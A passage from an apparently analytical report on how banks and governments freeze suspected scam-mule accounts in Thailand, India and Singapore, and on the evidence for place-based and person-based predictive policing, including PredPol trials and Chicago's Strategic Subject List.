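Banks can also limit the use of flags to choosing accounts for human review. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the real mules among the 108,900 flagged accounts and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent ones. They would confirm 8,100 mules and 4,995 innocent accounts, a precision of 62%. But this improvement depends on new information, such as a customer's explanation or an invoice. Reviewers who look at the same features as the tool will tend to repeat its mistakes. At 20 minutes per account, the reviews would also take 36,300 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 20 people.

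### Thailand's tainted money

Investigators can start from a reported fraud and follow the money instead of searching every account. The base rate of mules is high among accounts that victims paid directly, and far higher than among accounts in general. The rate falls with each further transfer, because mules spend stolen money in ordinary shops.

Thailand ran into this problem in September 2025, after police and commercial banks began following stolen money through more accounts to recover it for victims. The central bank acknowledged that this had led to more suspensions and affected more citizens, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025). Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the central bank, said "we have to cast a wide net" because victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, and by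 then the criminals have moved the money and bought things with it.

The freezes hit shop owners and street vendors. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) describes a weekend of complaints on social media, followed by queues at cash machines as people feared their accounts would be frozen next. A pork satay vendor in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken rice shop in Chanthaburi put up signs refusing bank transfers. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused the unusual withdrawals in September. Payment habits returned to normal by October.

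The Thai vendors had received money that really did come from a fraud, so this error was different from a model's misclassification. A scoring model might flag a student who opens an account and collects rent from ten flatmates, because the payments resemble a mule's, and better training data might correct that. But software could trace the money correctly and still lead a bank to freeze the account of someone who had only sold lunch to a mule. To avoid this, investigators have to ask what the recipient gave in exchange for the money, and the government has to decide whether the vendor or the fraud victim should bear the loss.

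Officials denied that these were account freezes. In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the digital ministry's permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, said that banks had suspended only the sums traced to suspicious accounts and that customers could still use the rest of their balance. A full freeze required a formal seizure order. But vendors described losing access to their accounts, and banks soon promised to stop suspending accounts with no direct connection to a fraud, which suggests that banks had gone further than the official rule.

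The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) gives the best official figures. Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, which the authorities did not consider a significant increase. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases and released 11. Separately, more than 1,300 people asked the anti-scam centre to unblock an account. Only 300 gave the centre the necessary information, and about 10% of those got their accounts back.

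The 10% release rate does not show that 90% of the suspensions were correct. Officials kept most of the reviewed accounts blocked because they had a direct link to the stolen money, but a shop that served a mule has such a link too. The ministry said that the other applicants' accounts showed behaviour consistent with mules, which is better evidence but doesn't cover the 1,000 people who did not complete their requests. If the 10% release rate held for all 10,000 suspensions, about 1,000 innocent customers would have lost access to money in five days.

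The authorities' main remedy was to release innocent customers' money faster. Banks had taken three to seven days to do this, and the new guidelines gave them four hours, or at most one working day. Khaosod English reported a shorter target of two hours, with three review sessions a day. To decide which accounts to release, officials compared each account's transactions with normal use and checked the holder's name against police and anti-money-laundering watchlists. The central bank also promised a system to unblock innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint. Suspensions could last at most seven days unless the police found grounds for a formal seizure.

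By August 2026 the government wanted broader powers again. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026) reports draft criteria under which every bank would suspend a named mule's electronic transactions, and banks would freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime. Banks would then face the full base-rate problem again, because they would have no reported theft to trace. The government's spokesperson acknowledged that the measures might affect innocent citizens and referred those citizens to the hotline.

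### India's courts disagree

In India, account holders have challenged freezes in court. In *Ashish Rawat v. Union of India* (2026), two judges of the Allahabad High Court considered eleven petitions together. One petitioner's bank stopped transactions over two transfers, of 60 rupees and one rupee, together worth less than a US dollar. A schoolteacher lost the use of a salary account in November 2024 over a single credit of 10,000 rupees and could not make home loan payments from it. A retired government employee complained that banks had frozen 931,759 rupees across several accounts, including a pension.

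The legal dispute is about two sections of India's criminal procedure code of 2023. Section 106 allows a police officer to seize property suspected of being stolen or connected with an offence, but the officer must report the seizure to a magistrate at once. Section 107 requires the police to ask a court to attach the proceeds of crime, and the court can give the holder 14 days to explain why the property should not be attached. India's Supreme Court decided in 1999 that police can seize a bank account as property. Section 107 did not exist then, so judges now disagree about which section governs a freeze.

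In January 2026, the Delhi High Court held in *Malabar Gold and Diamond Limited v. Union of India* that police may use section 106 only to secure evidence, and need a magistrate's order under section 107 to freeze suspected proceeds. Malabar, a jeweller, had sold about 142 million rupees' worth of gold to a company that other people later accused of fraud. By the end of March 2025, banks had put more than 8 million rupees of Malabar's money on hold on police instructions. Nobody had complained about Malabar, and the authorities could not show that it had taken part in the fraud. The judge told them to have the accounts unfrozen.

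The Delhi judge followed earlier rulings from Kerala and Bombay. The Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge to the Kerala decision, but such a refusal does not settle the law nationwide.

In April the Allahabad judges took a middle position, holding that police can order a freeze under section 106 without a magistrate's approval or advance notice to the account holder, but only for the suspected amount. The officer must specify that amount and report to a magistrate, and the bank must promptly tell the account holder what it has done and why. The judges gave the banks a week to restore the petitioners' accounts and hold back only the disputed sums.

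Karnataka's High Court also sided with the police. James (2026), in *'Money Flies' In Cybercrimes; Police Need Not Obtain Prior Magistrate Approval*, reports the August ruling, in which the judge imagined a victim who loses 5 million rupees and contacts the police immediately. The police would have to freeze the receiving account within seconds or minutes to save the money. By the time a magistrate approved the freeze, the money "may have travelled through ten accounts" or disappeared. The actual case concerned a gold retailer under investigation for taking unregulated deposits. The judge still let the retailer use its frozen accounts to pay taxes.

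The argument from speed is strong when a victim reports at once. A magistrate can make an interim order under section 107 without warning the account holder, but even a quick application takes time. The argument is weaker in Thailand, where victims report after 20 hours on average and the fastest transfers have already happened. It also justifies only the first hold, not keeping the schoolteacher's account frozen 16 months later. Nor does it justify stopping a whole account to secure 61 rupees.

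The Allahabad compromise fits this argument best, but it depends on officers reporting their own freezes. The judges found that police had not complied with section 106 in ten of the eleven cases. If holds expired automatically unless a magistrate confirmed them, police could still freeze accounts quickly and would have a reason to report the freezes. Thailand's seven-day limit is similar, although police there decide whether to seek a longer seizure.

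India's Home Ministry issued a national procedure on 2 January 2026. According to the extracts in the Allahabad judgment, banks can hold a reported sum quickly after an electronic notice, but police should order the seizure of an account only after registering a criminal case, and must send a copy of the registration with the order. Investigators may also contact the holder and the bank first and allow a reasonable opportunity to explain the payment, though this step appears to be optional. Neither the Delhi nor the Allahabad court applied the procedure, because the freezes they reviewed predated it. The procedure also relies on section 106 for seizures, which is the police position in a legal dispute that only the Supreme Court or parliament can resolve.

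### When the victim objects

Singapore's police can also restrict the accounts of people they consider victims, including those who insist on paying. Sun (2025), a minister of state for home affairs, made the government's case for this power in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*. Sun told parliament about a 64-year-old woman who had met a man online who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. She sent him about S$400,000 over roughly two years, and kept paying while her family and the police tried to convince her it was a scam. They had no legal power to stop her. In the first nine months of 2024, victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of reported scams, which accounted for 94% of losses.

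The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out the rules that have applied in Singapore since 1 July 2025. Police can issue a restriction order if they reasonably believe that someone will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect that person. Singapore's seven main retail banks must block the person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can ask the police for access to their money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

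The base-rate problem is small here because police investigate one person's payments and try persuasion before they issue an order. They can still be wrong, and the person may then have to prove to them that a distant partner or an unusual investment is genuine. The stronger objection is that an order overrides an adult's decision about their own money, even when the police are right.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that an official may hold back someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because nobody wants to fall into the river. Scam victims are in a similar position. The woman wanted to marry, and her payments could not have made that happen. But Mill's exception assumes that the traveller has not heard the warning, whereas police issue a restriction order because the victim has heard it many times and rejected it. Hazel Poa, a member of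 parliament, proposed letting people opt out of these orders in advance, arguing that they have a right to decide how to use their money.

Sun rejected the opt-out and argued that the time limit already respects autonomy. If the person still wants to pay after 180 days, "the responsibility must lie with the individual". The government also pointed out that relatives and public funds often have to support a victim who has lost everything. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary order, because a skilled scammer can prepare a victim to distrust the police, and rejecting a warning in the first few weeks is therefore not good evidence of a free choice. After six months of counter-evidence and conversations with family, it is harder to attribute the person's belief solely to the scammer.

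Police have used the power less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, but the Singapore Police Force issued 18 in the first year. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) gives the most detailed results, covering the 12 orders issued by 15 February. Police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had lasted the maximum period and nine were still in force. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but so far they give little evidence that the extra time changes victims' minds.

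The orders also restrict more than they need to. Lawmakers asked the government to exempt automatic bill payments, and the government wanted to exempt joint accounts that need both holders' approval for a payment. Banks replied that their systems could not easily do either. A spouse who was not deceived can therefore lose access to a joint account. Ten of the first 12 people under these orders had to ask the police for living expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. By March 2026 the government had decided not to prioritise more selective limits, because they would require major changes to the banks' systems. Nizam Ismail, who accepts that the powers are necessary, told Fintech News Singapore that such an intrusive law should have included "stronger safeguards for financial autonomy". Because there are few orders, the cost of better bank software is harder to justify, but staff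 could probably handle the exceptions by hand.

### Restrictions on mules

Since October 2025, Singapore has also restricted people who have helped scammers, under its Facility Restriction Framework. Goh told parliament that it covers people who have been warned for a mule-related offence, paid a fine to avoid prosecution, or been prosecuted or convicted. It also covers people still under investigation if police judge that they may help scammers again. A person can therefore face restrictions without a court finding them guilty. The Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access to Facilities for Scam Mules* (2025) adds that the force notifies those affected and handles their appeals itself.

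By 30 June 2026, the framework covered 1,423 money mules, 1,439 people involved in misusing phone lines and 53 involved in misusing companies. The police did not say how many had convictions and how many were only under investigation, which is important for judging how fair the framework is.

The restrictions can cover online banking, cards, cash machines, new phone lines and some uses of the national digital identity. From April 2026 they also covered new cryptocurrency accounts. People can still receive their salaries, withdraw money at a bank counter, and use their digital identity for voting and healthcare. The restrictions are much milder than a full freeze, and they are aimed at a real risk. Goh described a woman who received a conditional warning in 2024 for letting scammers use her account, then let them use her accounts at two other banks. One of those accounts later received S$8,000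 from another victim.

Banks and phone companies have so far applied the framework voluntarily or under their regulators' rules. Parliament passed a law on 9 September 2026 that will let police order a company to limit its services to a suspected or known mule for up to three years, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Goh said first-time mules would generally face one year of limits. The law will take effect on a date the minister chooses.

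The same law creates account disabling orders, which carry a greater risk of false positives. Police can issue one if they suspect that someone has used an account for a scam or will do so. The order can last for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. Goh said that the government had set a lower threshold than in existing criminal procedure so that police could act before a scam takes place. An order can name a particular account or set conditions that a company must use to identify and disable suspicious accounts. If those conditions matched even 0.1% of innocent accounts, the company could disable more accounts belonging to innocent customers than to mules.

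Members of parliament asked for an independent appeal channel and a fixed response time. Goh promised to publish the appeal timeline before the orders come into use, but the Commissioner of Police or a senior officer will decide the appeals. The government does not want to make reinstatement too easy because it expects scammers to coach mules on how to appeal, just as they coach victims on what to tell their banks. A bank can also disable an account on its own initiative after receiving police information, and the customer then depends on the bank to reconsider. From October 2026, local banks are to offer a basic account to nearly every citizen or permanent resident who loses an ordinary one.

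Several members also asked the government to publish the number of orders and appeals, and Goh said it would consider this. Those numbers would help, but appeals measure error as poorly here as they do for blocked websites. Police would have to investigate a random sample of disabled accounts to measure the precision of the orders.

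## Predicting where crime will happen

Singapore's new account disabling orders will cover accounts that police expect scammers to use, so they will depend partly on prediction. Police have more experience of predicting street crime. For over a decade, some forces have used software to estimate which city blocks will have burglaries, car thefts or assaults in the coming hours or weeks, and have sent patrols there. Researchers have tested some of these forecasts in randomised trials.

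### Hot spots policing and place-based prediction

Crime clusters in a small number of places. In Seattle, half of reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Hot spots policing concentrates police on small areas with a lot of recorded crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates this practice as effective at reducing crime overall.

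Place-based prediction estimates how much crime each small area will have in a particular future period, such as tonight's shift. An ordinary hot spot map shows where crime has happened, and police who use it assume the pattern will continue. A predictive model can give the same block a different risk on Monday and on Tuesday. The two approaches overlap a great deal. William Bratton, who promoted predictive policing as head of the Los Angeles police, described it in a 2011 interview as "hot-spot policing, significantly enhanced by technology". A forecast is therefore worth paying for only if it predicts crime better than a simple map of past crimes.

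### How the forecasts work

Kernel density estimation turns a list of past crimes into a smooth map. The software places a small hill over each crime's location and adds up the heights of the hills at every point. With the usual bell-shaped hill, a crime at distance d adds e^(−d²/2h²) of the hill's full height, where h is a bandwidth that the analyst chooses. If h is 200 metres, a crime 100 metres away adds 88% of the full height, one 400 metres away adds 14%, and one 800 metres away adds almost nothing. A small bandwidth produces a spiky map with peaks at individual crimes, and a large one merges separate hot spots. The basic method ignores time, so a burglary from last spring counts as much as one from yesterday unless the analyst removes old crimes from the list.

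PredPol, which became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, adds time to the calculation. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and uses a model that seismologists developed for earthquake aftershocks. Burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded, so one burglary raises the risk of another for a while. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and give each box the rate

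λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t. The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. The sum Σ includes every earlier crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers, ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

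In an invented example, μₙ is 0.02 crimes per day (one every 50 days), θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.2 per day, so θω is 0.06. The box had burglaries last Tuesday and on Sunday. On Monday these are six days and one day old, so the rate is 0.02 + 0.06e^(−1.2) + 0.06e^(−0.2) = 0.02 + 0.018 + 0.049, or 0.087 crimes per day. Without another burglary on Monday, Tuesday's rate is 0.02 + 0.06e^(−1.4) + 0.06e^(−0.4), or 0.075. A new burglary on Monday would raise Tuesday's rate to 0.124.

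The software estimates μₙ, θ and ω from a year of crime records. Starting from guessed values, it calculates how likely each crime is to have been an "aftershock" of each earlier one. For a burglary in this box on Tuesday, the probabilities would be 53.6% for Sunday's burglary, 19.7% for the older one and 26.7% for the background rate. The software then uses these probabilities to improve its estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

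Officers receive a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates. A box on this list may still be unlikely to have a crime. In the example, the chance of at least one burglary on Tuesday is only about 7%. The formula raises the estimated risk only in the box where a crime happened, but other self-exciting models also raise it in neighbouring streets.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Mohler and colleagues tested forecasts that patrol officers had not seen, so that patrols could not affect the results. In two districts of Kent, England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift. The Kent test covered 58 days in early 2013, and the Los Angeles test covered 234 days in 2012 and 2013. The table shows the share of crimes that happened inside the chosen boxes.

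| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the last seven days' crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, but missed at least 90% of crimes. It also saved time, since the analysts spent 1.5 to 4 hours a day on their maps. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that several members of the research team had a financial stake in PredPol.

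It is unclear how much of the algorithm's advantage came from modelling aftershocks. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, and 62% were still the same a month later. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes stayed the same from day to day. The algorithm was therefore mostly choosing stable hot spots, and the analyst may have done worse by focusing on the latest crimes. The fairest comparison would be with a simple map of the whole past year, because the algorithm used a year of data. Mohler and colleagues did not include such a map in their trial, though they cite earlier tests on historical records in which similar models beat standard hot spot maps.

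In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing with real crime records from Baltimore, in eight settings with different numbers of officers and types of data. On average, a PredPol-style model led simulated officers to more crimes than kernel density maps did in seven of the eight settings. Maps based on a single month of crimes usually came last. But by the final day, kernel density maps with at least a year of history did best in six settings. The simulated officers detect crimes but don't prevent any, so the results measure only accuracy. The crimes they detect also feed into the next day's forecast, which can distort it.

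The worst published accuracy figures come from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compares crime reports with 23,631 predictions produced for the city's police in 2018 by the maker of PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet across and a shift of just under 12 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Plainfield police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so the low rates are unlikely to be the result of patrols preventing the predicted crimes.

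These rates sound worse than they are, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that had roughly one relevant crime a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster would have been right about 1.4% of the time. The share of relevant crimes the software anticipated is a more useful measure, and it was 10% (34 of 336). This is close to the result in Maidstone, but Maidstone's boxes covered only 0.11% of a large district, while Plainfield is small and had twice as many boxes a day. The Markup did not compare the software with a map of past crimes, so its check cannot show whether police would have done better without the software. But the company had warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well where there is little crime.

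### Whether they reduce crime

An accurate forecast prevents crime only if police use it well. A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, most directly tested what forecasts add to ordinary hot spots policing. According to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), three police districts received maps from a statistical model and three similar districts used conventional maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for operations against property crime. The model used logistic regression to estimate the chance that each block-sized cell would have at least one property crime in the next month. The maps showed cells above 40% in orange and those above 60% in red.

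RAND found no statistically significant difference in crime between the districts with predictive maps and the comparison districts. The trial covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The districts with maps also never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, two of the districts with maps had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. Those two had dedicated patrols that did not have to answer routine calls, so the tactics may have mattered more than the map. The forecasts changed so little that staff switched from running the model weekly to running it monthly.

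Mohler and colleagues measured crime reduction only in Los Angeles. In three police divisions, they randomly chose each day whether officers would receive maps with boxes chosen by the algorithm or by an analyst, for a total of 510 test days. The two kinds of map looked identical, and officers did not know there was a difference. Officers were told to spend their spare patrol time in the boxes. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this was a reduction of 4.3 crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The estimated reduction for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

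Mohler and colleagues calculated the 7.4% reduction against a week with no patrols in the boxes. CrimeSolutions wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. The gap between the algorithm and the analysts is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Patrol time was also not random. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, which would link extra patrols to lower crime even if patrols had no effect.

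Each day was randomly assigned either the algorithm's maps or the analyst's, so comparing total crime on the two sets of days is a cleaner test. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. If the algorithm's advantage was as large as the estimates imply, its maps would have prevented about 20 more crimes there than the analyst's, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

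Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, studied how police should use crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. One group policed as usual, without forecasts. In the other three, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll-call. Two of those groups also had a dedicated car patrolling the areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The forecasts came from HunchLab, software that combines past crimes with features such as housing density and distance to the nearest school. It chose three areas per district for each eight-hour shift.

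Over three months, the areas with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes than expected from the districts without forecasts. The p-value was 0.208, so a difference at least this large would be fairly common even if the cars had no effect. The equivalent areas in the five districts without forecasts had only 68 property crimes during the test shifts, so a 31% reduction would be about 21 crimes. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made little difference. In a separate three-month test on violent crime, areas with marked cars had slightly more violence than expected, but this result was not significant either.

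The Philadelphia trial cannot show whether the HunchLab software added anything, because no group sent marked cars to ordinary hot spots. Ratcliffe and colleagues report its accuracy in the districts where officers did not receive its forecasts. There, the predicted areas and the blocks around them covered 7% of the land and contained 14% of the property crimes. The researchers had limited the software by requiring it to choose three boxes even in quiet districts. HunchLab also varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had been bored by returning to the same place.

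None of these trials shows that patrols based on forecasts prevent more crime than patrols based on a good hot spot map, and none was large enough to rule it out. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that were randomised, took place in the field and checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

### Current use and the British crime map

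The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers but said it had not bought the prediction code. American companies now mostly sell forecasting as part of larger police software packages. In Britain, Amnesty International found that 32 police forces had used geographic prediction tools at some point, though fewer may use them today.

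In an August 2025 press release, the UK government announced plans for a real-time crime map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime is likely to happen and be in use by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from UKRI, the public research funder that runs the project, adds theft, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls to the list of crimes. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* reported initial funding of £4 million and a prototype due in April 2026.

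The map is still in development. *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme to make Britain's streets safer* describes it as work for the project's second phase, within a £50 million programme that also covers other research. Biometric Update's *Crime mapping in the AI era*, a comment article from June 2026, says that an earlier British police map showed crime street by street and cost much less than £4 million. That map only showed past crimes, so the new one will have to predict crime better to justify its extra cost.

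This will be difficult for the crimes the government has chosen. The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport were about property crime, which is more common and easier to forecast than violence. In Philadelphia's five comparison districts, only about 30% of eight-hour shifts had a violent crime anywhere in the district, and Ratcliffe and colleagues thought forecasting violence for single blocks might be beyond current methods. Much violence against women also happens at home, where a patrol would not see it. And if the map uses the behaviour of known offenders, a forecast about a street could amount to a forecast about its residents.

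### The case for transparent tools

In July 2026 the R Street Institute argued that police should adopt place-based prediction "with caution" and choose tools that outsiders can inspect. It favours risk terrain modelling, which estimates risk from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Officials can then see which features make a place risky and change them. The institute cites evaluations in five American cities, including Chicago, Kansas City and Newark, where crime fell after officials acted on the resulting maps.

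In Newark, the analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, describes another Newark project in which residents studied why gun violence clustered around small grocery shops. The residents interviewed owners and customers, the project installed lighting, and some violent crimes decreased.

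These examples give good reason to find out why crime happens in a place before sending police there. They are weaker evidence for the forecasts, because better lighting might have helped at any hot spot that residents could already name. The trial record does not clearly favour transparent tools either. Shreveport's police built their own model with a standard, easily explained method, and it did not measurably reduce crime. The most favourable accuracy results came from a commercial product, although its makers had published the formula. The R Street Institute accepts that it is hard to separate what an algorithm adds from what police would learn from "a well-drawn pin map". The best reason for transparency is that it lets outsiders compare the algorithm with such a map.

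### Hot spots without streets

For online fraud, the closest equivalents to a place that police can patrol are phone numbers, websites and payment accounts that appear in many reports, such as account R in the earlier example, which received money that several victims had paid. A program could rank these as PredPol ranks boxes, but PredPol's formula would fit them less well.

A street that had many burglaries last year will still exist next year, so its background rate helps predict future burglaries. A mule account opened last week has no such history, and scammers will abandon it once a bank notices. Nearly all of its predicted risk would have to come from recent crimes, and that risk could fade before police hear about those crimes. For example, if the risk halved every six hours, it would fall to a tenth of its starting level in 20 hours, the average time Thai fraud victims take to report.

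Street maps also depend on distance, and it is not obvious how to measure the distance between two accounts. Analysts could treat accounts as close if they share a phone or an owner, or if one has paid the other. But the landlord in the earlier example was only one payment away from a mule account, so a careless choice of measure would mark innocent people as close to crime.

The companies that supply numbers, websites and accounts may make better hot spots because they last longer. If one bank had far more mule accounts than others of its size, a regulator could require it to check new customers more carefully. That would be more like the work on Newark's vacant lots than like a police patrol.

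The evidence that patrols deter crime does not transfer to online fraud. A marked police car deters offenders because they can see it, but police usually act against a scam account by blocking it. Studies of street hot spots suggest that only some offenders move elsewhere when police arrive, whereas a scammer can replace a blocked number with a new SIM card. Wrongly blocking an account also does more harm than sending a patrol to the wrong street. The misplaced patrol mostly wastes officers' time, although the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that "bad things could happen there" too.

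The methods of the street trials apply to bank fraud better than their results do. Banks could have a model rank accounts every morning without acting on the ranking, while their usual fraud checks continue. Investigators would later count how many of the top 1,000 accounts received stolen money, and compare that with the count from a list of accounts that victims had already reported. If the model did better, banks could then test whether acting on its rankings reduces fraud. They would have to measure victims' losses across all accounts rather than count blocked accounts.

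## Predicting who will offend

Person-based prediction estimates how likely a person is to commit a crime, or be the victim of one, within a set period. A daily ranking of bank accounts comes close to this, because most accounts have a single holder. Police have mostly tried to predict violence this way. Amnesty International UK counted 11 British police forces that had used tools to assess individuals.

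### Lists, offender scores and victim scores

A list of known offenders records what police believe people have done, and investigators can in principle check whether each entry is true. A score for future offending estimates how likely someone is to offend, so one case cannot prove it right or wrong. If a score of 20% is accurate, about 20 of every 100 people who have it will offend. A score for the risk of becoming a victim uses much of the same data, but a high one is no reason to treat the person as a suspect.

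Police tools often mix up likely offenders and likely victims, although the two need very different visits from the police. They do so partly because gunmen and their victims tend to come from the same small groups. In National Technology News' *UK police accused of using 'racist' prediction tools*, Essex Police defended its model as a way to find both "the most harmed victims and the most harmful offenders".

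Most scores start from arrests, associates and age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force trains a logistic regression to estimate the chance that someone will be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim, in the next 18 months. The trained model starts at −6 and adds 0.8 for each arrest for violence, 1.5 if someone once arrested alongside the person has been shot, and 1 if the person is under 25. A 22-year-old with two such arrests and one such associate totals −1.9, which the logistic function converts to a score of 13%. A 40-year-old with none of these features scores 0.25%.

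The younger man's risk is about 50 times as high, so police would probably label it "high", but there is still an 87% chance that he will have no part in a shooting. His score also depends on things he may not have done. If one of the arrests was a mistake, removing it would cut his score to 6%. Without the associate, it would be 3%.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police ran the best-known trial of this kind of prediction. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the city's Strategic Subject List for RAND, the research institute that also studied Shreveport. The model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim by counting how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many later victims were linked to them through a shared associate. Recent links counted for more, and each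 extra link raised the estimate by more than the last. For some people, the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk. The developers considered such results unstable and capped them at "500+".

Police staff reviewed the scores, and in March 2013 the department sent district commanders a list of 426 people. The table shows how many people in each group became homicide victims over the next year.

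| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Not on the list, but linked by arrests to an earlier victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested in the past, with no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |

The people on the list were over 200 times as likely to die by homicide as Chicagoans without a criminal record, but more than 99% of them survived the year. Even a programme that protected everyone on the list would have prevented fewer than 1% of the city's 405 homicides.

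The police did not have such a programme. The model was meant to identify likely victims, but the department called the people it listed "persons of interest" and gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do about them. Most commanders told their officers to increase contact with the people on the list. Only one of the 22 districts formally visited people to warn them of their risk and offer services. Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of becoming a victim, but those listed were 2.88 times as likely as a matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting.

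That last result rests on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group, so it could easily be a fluke. The department attributed it to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were treating a forecast that someone might get shot as evidence that the person had committed a shooting.

According to Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system*, the department replied that RAND had tested an early version. That was a fair objection, and the developers reported a far better result for a later version, in which 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The department also said that three out of four shooting victims in 2016 were on the list, though Chicago magazine pointed out that nobody outside could check this. The figure may mean little, because later versions scored everyone police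 had arrested in the previous four years. In RAND's data, 79% of homicide victims already had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with an arrest record would have included about as many victims.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a risk score by July 2018. Only people who had been arrested could have one, so an arrest for speeding could qualify someone, but gunshot victims with no arrests were left out. The model counted arrests that ended in acquittal. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed members.

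Officials had wanted to offer help as well as punishment, which Christopher Mallette of the city's violence reduction programme, quoted in Digital Trends, called "the carrot and the stick". The inspector general found that the scores informed referrals to social services, but that commanders could also use them to choose people for tougher prosecution, and that officers included them in arrest reports. The department dropped the models in November 2019.

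### London and Pasco County

After London's 2011 riots, the Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix, which listed people whom officers linked to gangs and then gave each a harm score. routineactivity explains in *Offender scoring matrices* that the score combined recorded crimes with intelligence reports, which can be unproven tips. Some people on the list scored zero. After a review in 2018, the Matrix shrank by 31% in a year, to 2,676 people, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention of Met gangs matrix*.

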